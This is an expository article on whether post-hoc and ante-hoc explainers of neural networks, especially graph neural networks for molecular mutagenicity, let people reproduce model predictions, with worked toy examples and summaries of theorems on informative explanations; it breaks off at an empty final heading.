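# Whether Explanations of Neural Networks Let People Reproduce Their Predictions: Post-hoc and Ante-hoc Explainers

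## Neural network predictions and the two ways of explaining them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a description of a molecule, into a prediction. It does this by combining the input arithmetically with a large set of numbers called weights. People who rely on these predictions often want reasons for them, and researchers supply reasons in two broad ways. A post-hoc explanation comes from a procedure that runs on a finished network without changing it. An ante-hoc explainer is a part of the model that is trained together with the rest and produces an explanation from which the model makes its prediction. Supporters of the two approaches disagree, among other things, about whether a person who has the explanation could work out what the network will predict. In 2023 the designers of an ante-hoc explainer for molecules claimed that post-hoc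 explanations do not let people do this.

### Weights, and why a list of them explains little

In the simplest case, a model has one weight for each part of the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this case for images. The score for a class such as "dog" is $w^T x + b$, where $x$ lists the pixel values, $w$ holds one weight per pixel and $b$ is a constant. Here the weights explain the score, since a pixel with a large weight matters a great deal and a pixel with a weight near zero hardly matters.

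A deep network stacks many such steps with a nonlinear operation between them, and each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. The network that Simonyan and colleagues studied sorts images into 1,000 classes. Its last layer alone uses about four million weights to turn 4,096 numbers into 1,000 scores.

Training sets these numbers. The network makes predictions for examples with known labels, a loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and the training algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ is the set of all weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. After many repetitions, training stops and the weights stay fixed. From then on, the weights and the input together determine the prediction.

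A full printout of the weights, along with the network's design, would therefore be a complete explanation in one sense. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) acknowledge in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful to a model unless it is the complete model. But nobody can follow the printout, because the effect of a weight in a middle layer depends on the input and on the other weights. Even in a linear model, Ribeiro and colleagues argue, a user cannot make sense of a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a deep network needs a second, simpler model to approximate it. The simpler model necessarily leaves out some of what the network does.

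### Scores for the parts of an input

Feature attribution, the most familiar kind of approximation, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction.

Gradient methods compute how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes, with the weights fixed at their trained values. A large gradient means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input with parts removed, records the network's prediction for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In their example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

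SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, scores each feature using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

### A molecule as a graph

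Much of the argument about ante-hoc explainers concerns graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input.

A standard task is to predict whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it can cause genetic mutations. The laboratory answer comes from the Ames test. Umansky, Woods and colleagues (2026), in *AmesNet*, describe how it works: technicians expose special strains of bacteria to the compound under conditions that restrict growth, and growth after exposure is the sign of mutation. The version that regulators accept costs more than $10,000 per compound, so drug developers have good reason to want a prediction first. The usual benchmark for explainers, Mutagenicity, contains 4,337 molecules, which average about 30 atoms and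 31 bonds according to *NICE* (2026), a recent paper on explaining GNNs. (Some papers call this collection MUTAG, a name that others keep for a much smaller set of 188 molecules.)

The GNN begins with a short vector of numbers for each atom, recording facts such as its element. Each layer then updates every atom's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*, give a common form of the update:

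$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W\Big(h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{h_u}{c_{uv}}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ and $h_v'$ are the vectors of atom $v$ before and after the layer, $N(v)$ is the set of atoms bonded to $v$, $c_{uv}$ is a scaling factor, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W$ is the weight matrix, which is different for each layer. After three layers, an atom's vector contains information from atoms up to three bonds away. The network can then average all the atoms' vectors and pass the result to a small classifier, which outputs the probability that the molecule is mutagenic. The network uses the same weight matrices for every atom of every molecule, so reading them does not reveal which atoms determined a particular prediction.

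A subgraph explanation tries to answer this by picking out some of the molecule's bonds, or giving each bond a score between 0 and 1, and offering the result as the reason for the prediction. For a mutagenic molecule, the standard answer is a nitro group (NO2) or an amino group (NH2) attached to a ring of carbon atoms. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) shows an explanation of this kind, containing a carbon ring along with NH2 and NO2. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) leaves the ring out of the correct answer because carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules.

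A ring is not a warning sign of mutagenicity by itself, but it stabilizes the structures that make nitro and amino groups dangerous, as *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) explains. The effect of an amino group also depends on its neighbours. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) compares two computer-generated molecules that both contain NH2 on a ring. The one generated as mutagenic has an acetamido group (a small nitrogen-containing side chain) across the ring from the NH2, while the one generated as harmless has a chlorine atom next to it. Quantum-chemical calculations of the nitrenium ion, a reactive form of the amine whose stability is associated with mutagenicity, support this difference. Compared with aniline, the simplest such amine, an acetamido group across the ring stabilizes the ion by 17.9 kcal/mol, while a neighbouring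 chlorine destabilizes it by 3.4 kcal/mol. A person given only "NH2" as the explanation could not tell which molecule was generated as mutagenic.

### Explaining after training, or as part of it

A post-hoc method explains a GNN after it has been trained. The GNN first learns to classify molecules from labelled examples, without regard to explanation, and its weights are then fixed. The explainer then feeds it altered molecules or computes gradients through it. Nothing the explainer finds affects the predictions, so the GNN would classify every molecule the same way without it.

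With an ante-hoc method, the explainer and the classifier learn together. The explainer scores the bonds, the classifier receives the molecule with those scores applied, and training uses the classifier's errors to update both. For a new molecule, the explainer runs first and the classifier works from its output, so the classifier can't run without the explainer. Luong, Da Silva and colleagues (2023) built RAGE this way in *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization*. They also say the main attraction of post-hoc methods is flexibility, because these methods make no assumptions about the model or how it was trained.

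Two post-hoc explainers for GNNs recur in nearly every comparison. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, treats each graph as a fresh problem. Testing every subgraph is out of the question, since a molecule with 31 bonds has about two billion subsets of bonds. The method therefore attaches an adjustable number to every bond, a mask $M$, and improves it by gradient descent:

$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

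$A$ is the table of bonds, $X$ holds the atoms' features, $\sigma$ maps each mask value to a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each bond by its mask value. $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the trained GNN, with its weights $\Phi$ fixed, assigns to the class $y$ it originally predicted. A penalty on the size of the mask pushes the mask values of unneeded bonds towards zero, and a threshold then removes those bonds. A second mask can do the same for the atoms' features. The optimization starts again for each new molecule.

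PGExplainer, from Luo and colleagues, replaces the separate optimizations with one small neural network. For each bond, this network takes the vectors that the trained GNN has computed for the two atoms and returns a score, which sets the probability of keeping the bond. The method draws random subgraphs from these probabilities, runs them through the GNN, and adjusts the small network until the predictions on the subgraphs match those on the whole molecules. The trained network can then explain a new molecule in a single pass, and Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer. PGExplainer is still post-hoc because its training does not change the GNN's weights.

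Both methods give local explanations, which explain a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many inputs, such as which structures generally lead it to classify molecules as mutagenic. Ying and colleagues outline a way to build a global explanation from local ones, by aligning the explanations of many members of a class and merging them into a prototype. However, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter around one input may not matter to the model overall, and that features that matter overall may not matter around that input.

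### Where the line blurs

The distinction between post-hoc and ante-hoc explanations is less clean than it sounds, because a post-hoc explanation can still be truthful. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) shows this with counterfactuals. For graphs, *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change that alters the prediction. A separate algorithm usually finds it after training, so it is post-hoc. A counterfactual such as "without this nitro group the network would have predicted harmless" is true of the network, and anyone can check it by running the network on the altered molecule. However, it covers only one case and does not carry over to others.

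Sokol and Vogt find that even transparent models can be hard to understand. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, can be inspected at every step. But people can't take in a tree with a great many branches, so someone has to extract a few short rules from it, which is itself a kind of post-processing. Even a readable tree can mislead people. When asked for the most important feature, they tend to name the one tested at the top, which may be wrong. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends partly on who is reading it.

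Attention is also hard to classify. Some GNNs learn attention weights, which set how much each neighbour contributes to an atom's update, and researchers often read these weights as an explanation. The network learns the weights along with its other parameters and uses them to make the prediction, which suggests that attention is ante-hoc, but Luo and colleagues list it among the post-hoc methods in their comparison. It is probably more useful to ask whether the network computes its prediction from the explanation alone, which an ordinary attention network does not do.

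### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the two because an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose one component of a system learns from human-written justifications to write a justification for each decision. Its text may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that it has anything to do with the decision. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, where a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds.

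An explanation can also look absurd and still be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. The classifier had picked up a quirk of the data that a more plausible explanation would have hidden. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

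The same confusion can arise with molecules. In one example from Luo and colleagues, GNNExplainer returns carbon rings and part of a nitro group, while PGExplainer returns both nitro groups. They count PGExplainer's answer as correct, judging by what chemists know about mutagenicity. But if the GNN had relied on the rings, GNNExplainer's answer would be more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by answers that people supply for this reason. Luong and colleagues leave Mutagenicity out of their scoring of explanations because researchers do not agree on what its correct explanations are.

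Nobody can directly compare an explanation with a network's actual reasons, so researchers use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can change with the task and the model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass them all and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than label methods faithful or unfaithful. One test they describe uses the explanation to predict the model's decisions and counts how often the predictions match. A computer can run this test when the explanation is itself a small model, but a person has to make the predictions when the explanation is a few chemical bonds or a heat map.

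## The argument from fixed weights, premise by premise

In May 2023 Mert Kosan, Arlei Silva and Ambuj Singh turned a test of this kind into a requirement. In the first version of the paper on RAGE, they argued that a good explanation lets people predict what the model will do, and that post-hoc explanations fail at this because they depend on fixed weights. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

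1. A good explanation lets a person approximately reproduce the model's decisions on new inputs.
2. A post-hoc explainer computes its explanations against one fixed set of weights.
3. The prediction often depends on parts of the input that lie outside the explanation.
4. So a person who has the explanation, but not the weights, cannot reproduce the decisions.
5. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and only some of them are explainable. So explanation should shape the training.

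The last premise could be true even if all the earlier premises were false, because it is about which model to train, not what a reader can do with an explanation.

The wording of the requirement has since changed. In the 2023 abstract, explanations had to be informative enough to enable "humans" to approximately reproduce the predictions. In the revised abstract, Luong and colleagues no longer mention humans and add that "a good explainer can be repurposed as a predictor". They still promise in the introduction that "the user" will be able to reproduce the model's decisions on new input. These are quite different promises, because a computer program can be an excellent predictor without anybody having learned anything from it.

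### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Sufficiency is the easiest meaning to test. Researchers keep the trained model as it is, feed it only the explanation, and check whether its prediction stays the same. For a molecule, that means deleting the bonds outside the explanatory subgraph and running the graph neural network again.

To measure retraining reproducibility, researchers replace every molecule in the dataset with its explanation, train a new GNN on these explanations, and test the GNN's accuracy.

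Simulatability is about people. Someone studies the explanations and then tries to predict the model's output. This is what the 2023 abstract described.

Luong and colleagues use "reproducibility" for a retraining experiment. They kept the highest-scoring bonds of each molecule in Mutagenicity, trained a new GNN on what was left, and found that the ante-hoc explainers did better than the post-hoc ones. The experiment involved no people, and the new GNN had to predict the molecules' class labels rather than the original model's decisions. It could therefore do well on the labels and still disagree with the original GNN wherever the original makes a mistake.

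### Two models that always agree

A small example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose two models take three features as input, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each present (1) or absent (0). Model A computes the score $2a + b - 3c$ and model B computes $a + 2b - 3c$. Each outputs "yes" if its score is above zero.

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Score of A | Score of B | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
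| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −3 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The models agree on all eight inputs. Both output "yes" exactly when $c$ is absent and at least one of $a$ and $b$ is present.

We can credit each feature of the input (1,1,0) with its weight times its value. In model A, $a$ gets 2 and $b$ gets 1, so $a$ ranks first, while in model B $b$ ranks first. Both rankings correctly reflect the arithmetic of their own model.

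Suppose the explanation of A's answer is "$a$". It passes the sufficiency test because deleting $b$ changes the input to (1,0,0), where A's score is 2 and the answer is still "yes". But a reader who concludes that $a$ means "yes" will be wrong about (1,0,1), where A's score is −1. The rule "yes if $a$ is present" is right on five of the eight inputs, the same number as always answering "no" without seeing any explanation.

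Retraining gives a different result again. If each input is reduced to the one feature that pushes hardest towards A's answer, the three "yes" inputs become $a$, $a$ and $b$, four of the "no" inputs become $c$, and (0,0,0) stays empty. A new model trained on these explanations can get all eight answers right, because $a$ or $b$ now always means "yes" while $c$ or nothing always means "no". But finding out which feature to keep requires running model A on the input first, and a person who has only old explanations doesn't have A's output for a new input.

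So the same way of explaining can pass the sufficiency and retraining tests and still leave a person guessing.

Real models differ in their reasons for a prediction in much the same way. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP scores on the cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. For criminal defendants in one dataset whom a tree-based model and the linear model both classed as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the linear one.

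### Is reproduction the right aim?

Predicting the model is only one reason people want explanations. A developer debugging a model wants to find faults. When LIME gave weight to the header word "Posting" in a classifier of religious posts, it exposed a serious fault that people could see without being able to predict the classifier's other decisions.

People affected by a decision often want to know how to change it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes giving counterfactuals to anyone affected by an automated decision who asks for one. If model A turned down an applicant with features (1,0,1), the counterfactual would be "without $c$, the answer would have been yes". The applicant can act on that without being able to predict the model's other answers. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds contesting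 decisions and regulating algorithms as further aims. It also points out that businesses like explanations that highlight a few features, partly because these keep the full model secret and make it harder to game. An explanation that let customers reproduce the model would defeat that purpose.

Reproducing a model's predictions is also not enough by itself, because a person could predict them and be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race could mimic COMPAS fairly well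 even if COMPAS never uses race.

A narrower requirement may suit more of these purposes. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) require an explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change under a stated family of interventions, such as masking a word. They also require the model to have met such interventions in training, so that its response to them is meaningful. Model A's scores on (1,1,0) satisfy the prediction requirement, since the 2 credited to $a$ is exactly how much the score falls when $a$ is removed. The scores do not predict, and were not meant to predict, what would happen if $c$ were added.

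Reproducing a network's predictions is still a reasonable aim. A chemist who wants to apply what they learn about one molecule to the next needs to do something very similar. But reproduction is too broad as a definition of a good explanation, and a post-hoc method that doesn't make it possible may still serve a developer or a rejected applicant well.

### Why dependence on the weights is not a fault

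Post-hoc explainers do compute their explanations from fixed weights, but it is less clear why this should count against them. An explanation of a model ought to depend on its weights, because an explanation that stayed the same whatever the weights were could only describe the data.

There is a more careful version of the complaint, which is that explanations vary with irrelevant details of the weights. Models A and B look like a case of this, since they always give the same answer and yet get different explanations. Whether the difference is irrelevant depends on what one is explaining. SHAP, as Thackshanaramana notes, uses only the mapping from inputs to outputs, together with how often the feature values occur. For a linear score, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

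$$\varphi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

where $w_j$ is the weight, $x_j$ is the feature's value and $\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ is its average. If all eight inputs are equally common, every average is ½. On (1,1,0), model A then gives 1 to $a$, ½ to $b$ and 1½ to $c$, and model B swaps the values for $a$ and $b$. If one explains the yes-or-no answer instead, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, both models give 1/12 to $a$, 1/12 to $b$ and 11/24 to $c$. The disagreement has vanished, because as yes-or-no rules the two models are identical. In both calculations the absence of $c$ also comes out as the most important fact about the input, which multiplying weights by values had missed entirely.

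Explanations therefore often depend on the weights only through the model's outputs. PGExplainer is an exception because it also uses the GNN's internal vectors.

I think the argument here conflates the claim that the explanation depends on the weights with the claim that it leaves them out. An explanation must depend on the weights to contain any information about them.

 The real work in the argument falls to the claim about what lies outside the explanation.

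### What one explanation leaves out

Luong and colleagues say that users cannot reproduce the model's behaviour because predictions often depend on parts of the input that the post-hoc explanation omits. The example supports this. Model A answers "yes" to (1,1,0) partly because $c$ is absent, but the explanation "$a$" omits $c$.

Even a complete list of the relevant parts may not be enough, because a reader also needs to know what the model does with them. In Rudin's example, a heat map of a husky photograph looks essentially the same whether it shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" or for "transverse flute". The same problem arises with the molecules that have an NH2 group on a ring, since the group's effect depends on its neighbours.

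The conclusion that the reader can't reproduce the model is therefore believable for a single bare explanation, but much less so for a collection of explanations. Suppose a reader of model A sees the scores for (1,1,0), which are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and then the score for (0,0,1), which is −3 for $c$. The reader now has all three weights and can predict every answer. The scores for (1,1,1) would have revealed all three weights at once.

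*The Hidden Assumptions* treats this as a danger for companies, because giving people more numerous and more diverse explanations will "eventually risk revealing the model altogether". That helps somebody who wants to reproduce the model, but how quickly it happens depends on the model. Model A is linear, so what a reader learns from one input holds for all the others. For a deep network, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that a simple local model "can vary wildly" with the range of inputs it covers, and many local explanations may never combine into a usable picture of the whole. Theorems about how many models remain compatible with an explanation state these limits exactly.

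Madsen and colleagues make a similar case against post-hoc methods for language models, but they claim less than the 2023 paper did. They accept that each kind of post-hoc method can succeed in principle, but object that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it. Their position is easier to defend than the unqualified claim that post-hoc explainers "do not achieve this goal".

Ante-hoc models, the proposed remedy, also have fixed weights once training is over. RAGE's designers say that its classifier uses no information from outside the explanation, which would solve the problem of omitted input. But a chemist who looks at RAGE's scored bonds still lacks the classifier's weights, and needs some other way to get from the bonds to "mutagenic" or "harmless". So if missing weights were enough to make post-hoc explanations fail, RAGE's explanations would fail too.

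### Many good models, and the search for an explainable one

The last premise rests on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, give the usual definition of a Rashomon set:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(\tilde f(x), y)] + \epsilon \big\}$$

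Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models being considered, $L$ is the loss, $\tilde f$ is a reference model, usually the best one available, and $\epsilon$ is how much a model's loss may exceed the reference model's. If the loss counts wrong answers, models A and B belong to the same Rashomon set even with $\epsilon = 0$.

There is good evidence that neural networks have large Rashomon sets whose members get different explanations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller, Toborek and colleagues trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a dataset of news articles. Networks trained on the same dataset differed only in their random starting weights. Their output probabilities were almost indistinguishable, with average distances between 0.002 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet in most cases their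 feature attributions varied widely.

Spieker and colleagues found the same with GNNs. They trained 116 of them to predict a car's next action from a graph of the traffic around it, and kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the GNNs' feature rankings averaged 0.07, or 0.14 when the researchers counted only correct predictions. For a set of 100 tree-based models, the averages were 0.32 and 0.40. The rankings cover more than 40 features, and agreement was higher for the few most influential ones, so the low averages partly reflect differences in the order of features that hardly matter.

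It is harder to show that only some of these models are explainable. The closest thing to a proof is in *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026), which studies vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch. A popular way to explain such a network is to apply its final classification step to every patch, which gives a map of where in the image the network detects, say, an elephant. Schaffer and colleagues prove that a toy transformer can implement the best possible classification rule with infinitely many settings of its weights. The map highlights the object with some of these settings and the background with others.

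The same thing happens in full-sized networks. In one standard design, ViT-B/16, the object's patches scored higher than the background in 98.4% of images. When the same design was trained with a different optimization method, the figure was 6.4%. Nearly all the classifiers in the comparison had an accuracy above 88%, so accuracy doesn't indicate which kind of map a network will produce. This supports the premise well, though "explainable" here means explainable by one particular technique. A map that reliably scores the background higher than the object could still be useful to someone who knew to reverse it.

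Luong and colleagues cite Rudin for this premise, but Rudin makes a slightly different argument, that if a great many models are about equally accurate, the set probably includes a simple one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that a large enough region of good complex functions will usually contain a simpler function that is close to one of them, such as a polynomial of lower degree. By simple models, Rudin mostly means ones that fit on an index card, such as a short decision tree or a points-based scorecard. A GNN that scores bonds and then classifies the result is very different from these, although Rudin also approves of some image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and compute their predictions from the comparisons.

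Rudin adds that the effect may be weaker where the input determines the label, as with pictures of chairs, and stronger where outcomes are noisy. It isn't obvious which case molecules fall under. In the comparison by Luong and colleagues, four standard GNN designs score between 86.4 and 88.0 out of 100 on Mutagenicity, so quite different networks do about equally well. That makes a large Rashomon set likely, but it doesn't show that the set contains a model whose explanations a chemist could use.

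Even if it does, building explanation into training is only one possible response. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several equally good models and explaining the combination. Averaging models A and B gives $1.5a + 1.5b - 3c$, which returns the same eight answers and treats $a$ and $b$ alike, as the shared rule does. A and B can be trained as before, but anyone using the explanation would have to use the combined model for predictions too. The paper's experiments are encouraging, but it describes consistent explanation as an open problem.

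Madsen and colleagues prefer to change the training. They work at Guide Labs, which built the interpretable language model they describe, so they have a stake in the answer. Their method fixes in advance a library of concepts and how the model adds up their contributions, so every training run produces explanations in the same vocabulary. The runs still end with different weights, so two of them could credit the same output to different concepts.

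This last difficulty also affects a claim Luong and colleagues make for RAGE. They write that one can train a new GNN on RAGE's explanations, and that using the same input graphs "guarantees" that the original model's behaviour can be reproduced. But they also argue, against post-hoc explainers, that many settings of the weights fit the same data equally well. If so, a second GNN trained on the same graphs may end up with different weights and make different predictions.

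## How much one explanation reveals about a model

Two explanations were enough to recover model A because the reader knew it was linear. The same scores also fit countless nonlinear models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) builds a definition on this observation and proves which explanations meet it. Its theorems are the best formal support for the premise that a person can't reproduce a model from post-hoc explanations.

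### The models that remain possible

Suppose a reader knows in advance that the model $f$ belongs to some collection $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The reader then learns the model's prediction at one input, $x_0$. The models still in play are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \,\}.$$

Next the reader receives the explanation, $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, and can discard every model that would have produced a different one:

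$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{\, g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0) \,\}.$$

An explanation can easily rule out a few models and still be useless. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps at a cut, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero therefore rules out only the trees with a cut exactly through $x_0$. Moving that cut slightly gives a tree that isn't ruled out and has the same outputs on any data the reader is likely to check.

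Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether the explanation narrows what the model may do at other inputs. Draw $n$ inputs at random, call them $S$, and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give on them. With $\mathcal{F}|_S$ standing for that list, the explanation is informative for $n$ if

$$\Pr_{S \sim P^n}\big( \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S \big) > 0.$$

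In words, the explanation must have some chance of ruling out a combination of answers that the prediction alone allowed. A method is informative for $\mathcal{F}$ if this condition holds for every model in $\mathcal{F}$ at almost every input, once $n$ is large enough. It is fully uninformative if, for every model in $\mathcal{F}$ and almost every input, the condition fails for every $n$.

This standard is stricter than faithfulness. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it rules out no models that the prediction itself didn't. The standard also depends heavily on what the reader already knows. A gradient and a prediction together completely determine a linear model, but the gradient is useless to a reader who already knew all the weights.

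### Predicting one step ahead from a slope

Someone who knows only that a model with a single numerical input has output 1 and slope 2 at 0 can't work out its output at 1. For any number $c$, the model $1 + 2x + cx^2$ has that output and slope at 0, and its output at 1 is $3 + c$. This is 3 if the model is a straight line ($c = 0$), and can be any other number if it isn't.

Even when the reader knows a limit on the slope, learning the slope at 0 does not help them predict $f(1)$. Suppose the slope always stays between −3 and 3. The prediction $f(0) = 1$ then puts $f(1)$ between −2 and 4. Learning that the slope at 0 is 2 does not narrow that range, because the curve can bend sharply just after 0 and then rise or fall at a rate of nearly 3.

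A limit on curvature does help. If the slope can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$, then

$$\big| f(x) - f(x_0) - f'(x_0)(x - x_0) \big| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}(x - x_0)^2.$$

With $\beta = 1$, $f(1)$ must lie between 2.5 and 3.5, so the explanation narrows the range from six units to one. With $\beta = 10$ and the slope still limited to 3, $f(1)$ can lie anywhere from −0.75 to 3.95, which is not much narrower than the range without an explanation.

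The theorem on gradients follows the same pattern in any number of dimensions. Gradients are fully uninformative over all differentiable functions, even if the reader also knows a limit on the gradient's size. They become informative when the gradient is both bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two points differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the points. The Lipschitz condition is the general form of the curvature limit.

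The negative half holds because any model $g$ that matches the prediction at $x_0$ can be given the required gradient by altering it only in a tiny region around $x_0$. For any finite set of other inputs, this region can be made small enough to contain none of them. The altered model then has the same explanation as $f$ and the same outputs as $g$ on the whole set, so the explanation cannot rule out $g$'s outputs on those inputs. For example, adding the ripple $\frac{1}{1000}\sin(3000x)$ to $1 - x$ changes its output by at most 0.001 anywhere, but changes its slope at 0 from −1 to 2.

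That example also shows how little complexity can make a gradient uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are fully uninformative even for models that stay within a tiny distance of a straight line. Comparing the example model's outputs at 0 and 1 is enough to show that it falls. LIME fits its line to points spread around the input, so ripples like these should mostly cancel out. Günther and colleagues group LIME with the gradient methods, but their theorem is about the exact gradient.

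### Counterfactuals, SHAP and anchors

The other methods follow a similar pattern.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative over | Informative over |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients | functions with bounded, Lipschitz gradients |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | continuous functions; trees of any depth | trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
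| Closest possible counterfactual | none of the classes studied | continuous functions; trees of any depth |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | none of the classes studied | trees of any depth |

An ordinary counterfactual gives the reader the model's answer at one more point. If the model may be any continuous function, its answers right next to that point could be different. Suppose instead that the model's score is Lipschitz with $L = 2$, that its sign decides the answer, and that the counterfactual's score is −0.6. The reader then knows that the score stays negative, and the answer stays the same, within a distance of 0.6/2 = 0.3 of the counterfactual. If the counterfactual is the closest possible one, the reader knows without any such assumption that every input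 nearer to the original gets the original answer. Practical search algorithms do not guarantee that they have found the closest one.

SHAP scores can also leave a model's behavior at a new input undetermined, even though SHAP uses the model's outputs far from $x_0$. The version in the theorem holds some features at their values in $x_0$ and draws the rest from the data, so the scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a new input almost never shares an exact value with $x_0$, so a sufficiently flexible model can behave in any way there and keep the same scores.

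This holds even for generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. For such a model, SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution relative to that feature's average contribution. But if the functions can be arbitrarily jagged, knowing the contribution of age at 41.3 years doesn't help predict its contribution at 41.4.

An explanation can be accurate about one input and useless for the next. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models whose true feature contributions they could calculate, and compared these with the explainers' scores. On three tabular datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, where 0 means that the scores have exactly the right proportions, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On 2,000 synthetic formulas, all five explainers they tested became less accurate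 as the features interacted more. SHAP's low error on the tabular models shows that it described those models correctly at the inputs explained, but a reader needs more than that to predict their outputs for other inputs.

Anchors, a later method from the designers of LIME, are rules such as "over 60 and a smoker". Each rule has a precision, which is the share of matching inputs that get the same answer as the input being explained. If the precision is 95%, the exceptions could fall on any finite set of matching inputs, so the anchor doesn't rule out any combination of answers for that set. An anchor with 100% precision determines the answer for every matching input.

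Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative over the same rich classes. For anchors, this holds if they do not overlap.

### When attributions are no better than a coin toss

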